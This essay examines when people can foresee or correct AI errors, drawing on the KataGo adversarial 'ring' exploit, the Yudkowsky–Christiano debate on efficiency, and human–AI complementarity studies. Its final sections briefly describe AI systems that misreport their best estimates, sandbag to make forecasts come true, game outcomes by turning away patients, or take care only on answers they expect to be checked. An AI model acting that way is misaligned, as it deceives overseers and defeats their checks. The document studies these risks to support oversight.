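| Observer | Cases | Search effort | Exploitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go players, 2019–2022 | KataGo's ordinary games | Years of play and study | Nobody is known to have done it |
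| Wang and colleagues | Any game against a fixed copy of KataGo | 14% of KataGo's training compute | Yes |
| Pelrine | Any game against a KataGo bot | Studying the adversary's games | Yes |
| An amateur | Ring positions that someone else has found | None | Yes |
| Someone who knows GPT-5.4's score | Pairs of questions like those in OptimismBench | None beyond learning the score | Yes for the average of both answers, but not for either one |

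The search budget should include help from others. Wang and colleagues used the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor to find the ring trick. Once they had published the games, other players could use it after an evening's study.

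## What each standard allows a person to conclude

After that evening's study, a player should still trust KataGo's judgement over her own in an ordinary game, but she should trust her own when KataGo estimates its chances of winning at 99% and she can see that it is about to lose a ring of stones. There are four arguments for using facts about an AI's errors to decide whether to trust its next estimate, and some require much stronger assumptions than others.

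### Following the more accurate source

If an AI is more accurate than the experts, a person who can follow only one of them should follow the AI, provided that the new case resembles those on which the AI was scored and the score reflects how serious mistakes are. This holds whether or not anyone can foresee the AI's errors. The price model that is always 5 too high is still a better guide than an appraiser who is always off by 10.

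The cost condition fails more easily than it seems to. The most accurate of the rules for admitting patients with bleeding sent home more than a quarter of the patients who later had a bad outcome.

The other condition fails when an average covers a mixture of tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI on 3,957 questions like those that arise in supervising AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is unsafe. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% correctly, and the majority answer of three paid online raters was correct on 62.5%. But nearly a third of the questions tested knowledge of different cultures. On questions about deception, people were right unusually often where the model was wrong, and on questions about bias and fairness the reverse was true. Someone who has to catch a lying model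 therefore needs a comparison on deception questions as well as the overall average.

Knowing more about a case also changes which track record is relevant. If an observer knows that the professor has broken his leg, she should ask how accurate the formula is for people with broken legs.

### Correcting the more accurate source

The AI's greater accuracy does not imply that a person should never correct it, as the price model shows. That conclusion also requires that her corrections would not improve the AI's estimates. They might not improve them because she knows nothing useful that the estimate leaves out, in which case she can't correct its errors on sight, or because she knows something useful but handles it badly. A comparison of average errors does not establish either of these reasons.

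In Shi and colleagues' data, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. When exactly one of them was right, it was the people 45% of the time. Somebody who always followed Sonnet would score 65.3%, or 78.0% if they always knew when to follow the people instead.

Nobody could reach that 78.0%, however, because some of the people's correct answers were lucky. If two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing separate coins, at least one of them will be right 75% of the time, but no rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%. The 12.7% is therefore an upper limit on what people's answers could add.

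### Could a strong AI remove every foreseeable error?

Yudkowsky's example of the star contains a general argument: a strong enough AI would leave no error for us to foresee, because it could follow our reasoning and correct its estimate. Spelled out, this requires the AI to

- have all the information that the person uses,
- carry out the reasoning and correct its estimate, and
- report the corrected estimate.

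If all three premises hold and the AI uses its information perfectly, the conclusion follows. Let G be everything the AI knows, including everything in H, and let its estimate be f = E[Y | G]. Its errors average zero in every group of cases it cannot tell apart. Each group the person can tell apart is made up of these groups, so the errors average zero there too, even after she has seen f. But intelligence alone doesn't guarantee any of the three premises.

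The premise about information is easy to accept for a star, because nobody has private knowledge of its atoms. It is harder to accept for a house that only the appraiser has visited, or for a patient who has told only her doctor that she takes blood thinners. A more capable AI can infer more from the records, which reduces the expert's advantage, but some facts cannot be inferred from them.

An AI that has the information also needs something to make it look for the error. Stock traders can profit by correcting a price. The Arbital entry contrasts this with a company whose shares rise as soon as it dismisses its chief executive. Investors had known that keeping him was a mistake, but they couldn't profit from changing the company's decision, so the mistake lasted. For an AI, training has to supply the reward. KataGo's training didn't teach it to rescue a ring of stones, although an amateur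 could work out how, and even a billion search steps didn't make up for this. Telling an AI about an error may not be enough either, since GPT-5.4's answers still tilted the same way after it was warned about the tilt.

Finally, the AI may not report its best estimate. A forecaster who is penalized more for overestimates has a reason to guess low, and an AI may have been rewarded for being generous. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI judge, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that marks teaching videos from 1 to 5. Its marks differed from the pooled marks of 12 experts by 0.85 points on average, about the same as the median expert's 0.87. Yet it marked visual qualities 0.67 points too high on average, and qualities that a transcript could reveal 0.24 points too high. An expert who knows this can expect, before seeing the judge's next mark for visual design, that it will be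 too high. The bias nearly vanished on average when a GPT model did the marking, but its cause is unclear. Gemini may misjudge the visuals, or it may detect the faults and still give high marks. The study covered only 12 videos, and one researcher set the reference marks for measuring the bias after reading the AI's comments.

Someone could define "strong enough" so that it includes all three premises. The argument would then be correct, but it would not establish whether any particular AI is strong enough.

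### Doubting one's own objection

Being unable to foresee an AI's errors isn't enough for a person to conclude that she is probably wrong when she objects to its estimate. That conclusion is reasonable for an ordinary player who dislikes a chess program's move. But a person objects after seeing the estimate, so the conclusion requires errors she can't correct even then. Nobody can foresee whether the coin-toss price model will be 20 too high or 20 too low, yet the appraiser who objects to its figure is right every time.

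Even if she can't correct the errors on sight, the argument's conclusion is too strong. A small chance of a bidding war can raise a house's expected price above what it will probably sell for. Someone who objects that this estimate is too high will then probably be right, even though changing it wouldn't reduce its expected squared error.

How likely an objection is to be right depends on how often the AI errs in such cases and how often the person objects when the AI is right. Suppose that in one position in 1,000, KataGo makes a blunder that an amateur can see. If she spots all of these but also objects in 5% of sound positions, only about 2% of her objections will be correct. If she watches a game against someone who knows the ring trick, and half the positions contain a real blunder, the same skill will make about 95% of her objections correct.

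The AI's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often it is right when a person disagrees with it, because people mostly agree with it on the easy cases. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. Cases where it correctly contradicted a person's first answer made up 21% of the total, and cases where it wrongly did so made up 13%, so it was right in only about 62% of disagreements. A person's objection was still more likely to be wrong than right, but the odds were about 8 to 5, and a fairly good reason for objecting could reverse them.

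A person's belief that she can't correct an AI is also based on the objections she has tried so far. If she has a new kind of reason to disagree, her past failures are little evidence of whether that reason is sound.

### How much depends on efficiency

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the importance of efficiency in the comments under the Arbital entry. The dispute began with corporations, which some people say are already superintelligences. Yudkowsky argues that corporations aren't superintelligences because they aren't efficient. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* observes that they often seem strategically dumber than their chief executives.

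Christiano replied that he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that rest on epistemic efficiency. He takes the term to mean roughly "smarter in every way", whereas people usually discuss systems that are smarter than humans in some ways. He thinks the only fundamental change when a system becomes smarter in every way is how hard it is for humans to do anything useful, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes in kind. In his view, efficiency is enough to produce many interesting phenomena, but almost none of them require it. He also thinks that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and as a first step he is willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

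Yudkowsky answered that efficiency is an extremely plausible result of enough raw cognitive power. Market prices and game-playing programs are familiar precedents, and efficiency is one of several compact properties that distinguish superintelligences from corporations. People can also use it to reply briefly to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will believe or do something for a reason that a human could improve on. He conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but added that an AI that is efficient in no domain is irrelevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

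KataGo counts against that last point, because it plays ordinary Go far better than any person but isn't efficient relative to an amateur who has learned one trick. Yudkowsky's short reply works when the premises about information, correction and honest reporting hold, so it is safer to apply to questions about hydrogen atoms than to questions about house prices. Christiano is right that much can be said without efficiency, since the advice to follow the more accurate source requires only accuracy. His one exception matters to anyone who works with an AI, because she has nothing to add to its estimates if it is efficient relative to her. Otherwise she may have something to add, but she still has to use it well.

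### Whether people can use what they know

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores:

| People working with AI, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
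| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but when the AI was more accurate than the people, involving them made the results worse. In almost all of these experiments, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues give results for two of the three tasks that one research team studied using the same design. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%.

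Someone who switches between her own answer and the AI's without knowing which to trust will be more accurate than one and less accurate than the other, as happened with the hotel reviews. That doesn't explain the result for birds, where people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. If so, people correct an AI well mainly where it is less accurate than they are. "Never correct it" would then often be good advice about a more accurate AI, but only because people tend to misjudge when to correct it, which doesn't follow from the AI's greater accuracy.

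Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn how the AI errs. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. The typical participant did 30 cases in one session without practice, much like the appraiser who has never compared the model's figures with sale prices. When the AI explained its answers and participants got feedback, people working with AI tended to beat whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies could explain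 these results.

Newer studies show what happens to people's useful knowledge after they see the AI's answer. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. On the questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7 points higher with the help. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so reporting only the total would have hidden the loss of nearly half of the raters' useful corrections. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, showed a similar pattern. The raters weren't assigned in a way that proves the help caused the change, but a randomized trial points in the same direction.

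In that trial, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, had 259 clinicians decide how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw all its predictions. For others, it withheld the ones likely to mislead them and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions marked for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong:

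| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| **Predictions shown** | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| **Predictions withheld** | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction about a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't. Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed much less affected, but that comparison was exploratory.

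The researchers could withhold the right predictions because they already knew the diagnoses. In practice, a system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that people were right and an AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, but choosing between them by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

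People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's make the opposite mistake. In the data that Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while those whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Dong and colleagues had 12 experts mark videos alone, then showed them the AI's marks, some of which the researchers had replaced with errors. The experts often noticed these planted errors, giving them a lower agreement rating than a correct mark 77% of the time. But they revised their own marks about as rarely after a planted error (21%) as after a correct mark (17%). Where the AI's marks were genuine, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, though marking the same videos a second time may account for some of that.

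Berger, Analytis and colleagues propose having a person and the AI answer independently. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In simulations on ten datasets, using people's unaided answers, this was always more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. On these rounded figures, disagreements that the procedure resolves correctly make up about 21% of all cases. Always following the AI would have done equally well. The procedure therefore recovered the accuracy people lost by resisting good advice, but on average it was little more accurate than the AI alone.

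A more accurate AI may reduce what people contribute. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Someone who reasons perfectly can still fail to benefit from an AI if she doesn't know how its errors relate to hers. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that AI can make a person's decisions worse if she treats its opinion as independent of hers when it isn't. Suppose a doctor and an AI both start by putting the chance of a disease at 50%, and both raise it to 70% after reading the same X-ray. If she counts the two estimates as separate pieces of evidence, she will say 84%, but if the AI saw only what she saw, the answer is still 70%.

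Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's estimates. They assume that she knows how accurate she is, and that she can learn how closely the AI's estimates track hers by asking it as many questions as she likes. She doesn't know how closely the AI's estimates track the truth, because outcomes are slow or expensive to observe.

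If she did know, any information in the AI's estimates that hers lacked would help her. Without that knowledge, she can guarantee an improvement if the AI's estimates rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount and, for any given outcome, its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If they do, she can still guarantee an improvement as long as this tendency is weak enough compared with that minimum and the noise in her own estimates.

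Under their assumptions, this condition reduces to a comparison of covariances, which measure how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. To safely give the AI's estimates positive weight, she must be sure that they have a larger covariance with the truth than with her own estimates.

Suppose house prices in an area have a variance of 100. An appraiser's estimates are calibrated with a variance of 50, so her squared error is 50. The AI's estimates also have a variance of 50, and their covariance with hers is 30. She considers adding a fifth of the AI's departure from the average price to her own estimate:

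| Covariance of the AI's estimates with prices | Her squared error after adding a fifth |
|---|---|
| 40 | 48 |
| 30 | 52 |
| 20 | 56 |

The AI's estimates help only in the top row, but they tend to be higher for more expensive houses in every row, so an appraiser who knew only about that tendency might expect them to help in every row. If she knew that the covariance was 20, she could subtract a fifth instead of adding it and reach 48. If the covariance might be either 20 or 40, neither adding nor subtracting is safe. She needs some sale prices to settle the matter, because more conversation with the AI won't.

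Byun and Wilder also tested people's and language models' forecasts of the results of 43 survey experiments in the social sciences. People's forecasts had a squared error of 0.0104, which recalibration halved to 0.00524. The researchers then combined them with forecasts from an AI that had received different instructions:

| Instruction to the AI | AI's squared error | Correlation of its errors with people's | Combined squared error |
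|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary forecast** | 0.0285 | 0.22 | 0.00510 |
| **Predict and correct people's errors** | 0.0230 | 0.18 | 0.00520 |
| **Depart from its own first reasoning** | 0.0185 | 0.21 | 0.00519 |
| **Reason as a contrarian** | 0.0351 | −0.34 | 0.00490 |

The contrarian forecasts were the least accurate but improved people's forecasts the most, by about 6%, compared with about 1% for the most accurate AI forecasts. These gains are small, and 43 experiments are too few to rank the instructions with confidence, but the order fits the theory. Byun and Wilder ran similar tests on ForecastBench questions, but both the people's and the ordinary AI forecasts scored worse than always guessing 50% would have, so those results are weak evidence about how good forecasters should combine their estimates. Across both sets of questions, only the contrarian instruction on the survey experiments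 made the correlation negative. Asking an AI to disagree with a person therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch her mistakes.

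## Why an overseer may prefer errors that can be foreseen

An overseer who knows where an AI will fail can better decide where people may use it, which outputs to check, and when to switch it off. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry, and concludes that frequent but predictable failures can be better than rare, unpredictable ones. A safety engineer may therefore see unforeseeable errors as a defect, although Yudkowsky treats them as the mark of a superior mind.

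### Knowing where a system will fail

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, argues that AI developers should put predictability ahead of performance. Its main example is six self-driving cars that all score 62.5% on average. Car A does badly on winding roads and car B in fog. Two others do badly in combinations of bends and fog, and the failures of the last two follow no simple pattern. Car A's owner can avoid its failures by keeping it off winding roads, but the owner of the sixth car can't tell in advance which trips to avoid.

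A car that fails predictably can be the better choice even if it fails more often overall. Suppose car A always fails on winding roads, which make up 37.5% of trips, and never fails on straight ones, while car B fails at random on 10% of trips. A taxi firm that accepts at most one failure in 1,000 trips can use car A on straight roads, but it can't use car B anywhere. An insurer needs less information, because it can cover random failures if it knows how often they happen and what they cost, and if they are unlikely to happen all at once.

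*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which people can expect a system to work. It measures unpredictability by having each of a set of possible predictors forecast whether the AI will succeed, then taking the best score. Someone who knows the road can predict every failure of the simplified car A, which gives a Brier score of 0. If a car fails at random on 37.5% of trips, the best forecast is a 62.5% chance of success every time, which gives a score of about 0.23.

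Even rough predictions of this kind can be useful. In one test the paper describes, researchers trained a small program to predict whether versions of GPT-3 would complete data-formatting tasks correctly. Refusing every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Among the remaining tasks, the share of correct answers was 69%, up from 55% across all tasks.

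Predictability alone doesn't make a system acceptable, since a car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable. Even a simple system can make errors that are hard to predict. Anyone can understand a program that answers "no cancer" for every scan, but to predict which answers will be wrong, they would have to diagnose the patients themselves.

### The case for removing a known bias

A critic can reply that nobody should want a foreseeable error, because anyone who can foresee it can remove it. For example, if a price model is always 5 too high, its overseer should subtract 5.

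For numerical estimates this reply is right, and following it costs the overseer nothing. Let b be the residual she expects after seeing the AI's estimate, and v the variance of the residual around b. Her expected squared error is then

b² + v.

Adding b to the estimate removes the first term and leaves v unchanged, so the overseer can still tell which cases are likely to have large errors. The unforeseeable-error standard requires b to be zero but doesn't limit v. She also wants to know v, and she benefits if it differs between cases, because she can then concentrate her checks where it is large.

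Suppose two models value 90 flats and 10 unusual houses, and a coin toss decides whether each estimate is too high or too low. An appraiser has time to visit 10 of the properties, and a visit reveals the exact price.

| | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| **Size of error on flats** | 2 | 15 |
| **Size of error on unusual houses** | 60 | 15 |
| **Average squared error** | 363.6 | 225 |
| **Average squared error after ten visits** | 3.6 | 202.5 |

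The even model is more accurate, and nobody can foresee the direction of either model's errors. But an appraiser who knows where the uneven model makes large errors can visit the ten unusual houses and get much better valuations. So an AI can meet the unforeseeable-error standard and still give an overseer what she needs, if she can foresee when its errors will be large.

The critic's reply is weaker when nobody knows how to correct the failure. Someone can know that a car crashes in fog without knowing how to steer it safely there. Developers can retrain the car, but that produces a new system with unknown faults. After KataGo's developer trained it to resist the ring trick, new opponents found variations that still worked. An overseer may reasonably prefer a car that she can keep off winding roads to a retrained one that handles most bends but fails in unknown circumstances. Subtracting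 5 from a price model's estimates avoids this risk because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Expecting an error without knowing the answer

A user can expect errors in a model's factual answers and still be unable to correct them. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, rather than declining to answer. If it could answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline 16, so about 29% of its answers would be wrong. A user who knows this has good reason to look up any date that matters, but no reason to expect the date to be too early rather than too late, and an error in a name has no direction to adjust for.

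When a model declines to answer, the user learns where it would probably have failed. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a score that encourages such refusals by rewarding correct answers, penalizing wrong ones and leaving refusals unpenalized. Equal numbers of right and wrong answers give a score of zero, so a guess lowers the expected score if it is more likely to be wrong than right.

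The overseer also needs to know how bad the errors will be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) are harmless but some are catastrophic. Suppose 99 failures in 100 cost $10 and the other costs $100,000. Someone who has seen 50 failures has about a 60% chance of having seen only $10 ones, and may think failures are cheap. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters.

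### Can people anticipate an AI's failures?

Predictable failures help an overseer only if she, or a program she uses, actually predicts them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then asked again after showing them how a model had answered a different question. They trained a program on 18,972 such examples to imitate how people generalize, and compared its predictions with the actual answers of eight models.

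GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569, for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong. It came last for users who would demand 99% confidence, scoring 0.379, although the top score was only 0.392. Good answers to some questions had made people too confident that a model would answer others correctly.

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how unforeseen errors can make a better model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user may sensibly use the first model only for arithmetic, where it is always right. If she assumes the second can do all three and uses it equally for each, it will be wrong a third of the time.

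*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) looked for a level of difficulty at which people could safely trust a model. The study tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting text. The models made more errors on questions that people considered harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped predict failure. But the models also failed on some very easy questions, and GPT-4's near-perfect results on easier science questions were a rare exception. Someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers may not think to check its answer to 3,913 + 92.

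Models trained to follow instructions declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to judge the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They were reliable judges only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check.

These models are long out of date, but later work suggests that people can learn where a particular model fails. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them about its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). No comparison group answered the questions twice without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the gain.

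The lesson also made people worse at anticipating the model's failures on some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. An earlier study using the same descriptions found that they didn't improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may correctly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer herself.

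People may learn less from ordinary use than from such a lesson. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six language models, after reading a web page that described it accurately, oversold it or undersold it. Whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had felt working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they did on the tasks didn't. An overseer who relies on users' impressions may therefore learn more about how the model was described than about how it fails.

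### Scattered and systematic errors in long tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether newer agents fail more predictably. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. The agents' confidence had become better calibrated, but on the research tasks the newer models were no better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that always reports its average success rate is calibrated, but its reports don't help an overseer choose which results to check.

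The agents also often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become much more capable over two years but only slightly more reliable, though the study covered only two sets of tasks.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error changes from run to run. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and separated the error of its average answer from the scatter around that average. Suppose a house is worth 305 and a model values it at 290 on half its runs and 310 on the other half. Its average answer, 300, is 5 too low, so systematic error contributes 25 to its mean squared error. The scatter contributes the other 100, or 80% of the total.

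Across science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, scatter made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so the exact shares may not apply to current systems.

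Averaging a model's answers over many runs reduces the random part of its error, as pooling appraisers' estimates does, but leaves the systematic part unchanged. Averaging also can't undo an agent's actions, such as deleting a database.

More recent models also vary a lot between attempts at long tasks. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 54.6% on average, but would have scored 68.3% if someone had known which attempt at each task was best.

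In contrast, all 14 models overestimated how well their own work would score on hidden test cases, by 21 points on average. Their 80% forecast ranges contained the true score only 55% of the time, and in 44% of runs the score fell below the range. Before an overseer sees the next forecast, she can therefore expect it to be too high.

Subtracting 21 points would remove this bias on average, but not on every task. On two tasks that required models to cope with unfamiliar machines or regions, forecasts averaged 75 to 82 while actual scores were 24 to 33, so the corrected forecasts would still be more than 20 points too high.

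Agents aren't optimistic about everything, though. *AgentTime* (2026) asked three agents how long 222 tasks would take them. Depending on the agent, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were too long. To correct an agent's forecasts, an overseer needs to know how that agent errs on the quantity being forecast.

### Aims and honest reports

The accuracy and unforeseeable-error standards both compare estimates with outcomes, so an AI can meet either one whatever its goals are. A heating system may predict a room's temperature perfectly and still keep the room at 25°C when the owner wanted 20°C. An AI that forecasts 40 clinic visits and also handles the bookings can make its forecast correct by turning away any patients after the fortieth.

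Tests of reliability have the same limit. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. Hägele and colleagues found mostly scattered errors on long tasks, and infer that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they chose tasks with clear goals. They also worry that if developers train an AI towards the wrong goal, greater ability may remove the scattered errors and leave it pursuing that goal more effectively.

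An AI may also report something other than its best estimate. If g is its best estimate and f is what it reports, the residual has two parts:

Y − f = (Y − g) + (g − f).

The first part is the AI's own error, and the second is the gap between its best estimate and its report. An observer sees only the report f and the true value Y, so a report that is 5 too high could come from an honest mistake or from an AI that had a more accurate estimate and did not report it. If the AI distorts only a few of its reports, the gap may be as hard to detect as a price model's error on flooded houses.

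Comparing an AI's reports with its decisions can help an overseer judge whether it is exaggerating its abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their chances of success and let them decide whether to attempt tasks that penalized failure. The models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly consistent with the chances they stated. This suggests that they had overestimated their abilities rather than exaggerated them, although a model could also exaggerate to appear capable and make decisions to match.

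*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* raises a further problem with relying on an AI's forecasts of its own success. An AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could do worse on a task to make its forecast come true. The paper favors predictions from people or from a separate program, which can also learn from other systems' failures. These predictions can be less accurate than the AI's own. In the data-formatting test, the largest GPT-3 model's confidence in its answers predicted its success with a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the separate program (lower is better).

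### Questions that nobody can check

Suppose an AI gives numerical answers to 1,000 questions, and its overseer can check 900 of them. Even if the errors on those 900 average zero, the AI could be 50 too high on each of the other 100. If the overseer had picked the 900 at random after the AI answered, they would be good evidence about the rest, because the two groups would differ only by chance. But usually she can check the 900 because they differ from the others. They may be easier, concern the near future, or resemble the questions that developers used in training.

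Cole and colleagues measured how misleading a record on visible cases can be. They let agents test their work on some cases and kept others hidden. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, the work scored 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. The gap was about 11 points where the hidden cases came from the same source as the visible ones, and 24 where they differed by design. On a task about detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every submission had a perfect score on the visible data.

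More checking of the same kind didn't help. On two tasks, Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour and told some of them to keep their earlier version unless a change scored better on the visible cases. These agents changed their work less often, but their hidden scores were no better than the other agents'.

The 14 models ranked in nearly the same order on the visible cases as on the hidden ones, so the visible cases were still useful for comparing models. A good record can therefore show which AI to prefer without showing how far to trust it. The order can also mislead, since Gemini 4 Argon would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on its visible scores.

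Cole and colleagues could measure these gaps because they had the answers to the hidden cases. If checking is expensive but possible, an overseer can do something similar by paying experts to check a random sample of the AI's answers. The AI must not be able to predict which answers they will check, or it could be careful only with those.

She can't do this for a forecast about the year 2100. She can still ask the AI the same question 30 times, and if the answers vary widely, she knows most of them are wrong. But if all 30 agree, the AI may be right or may be making the same mistake every time.
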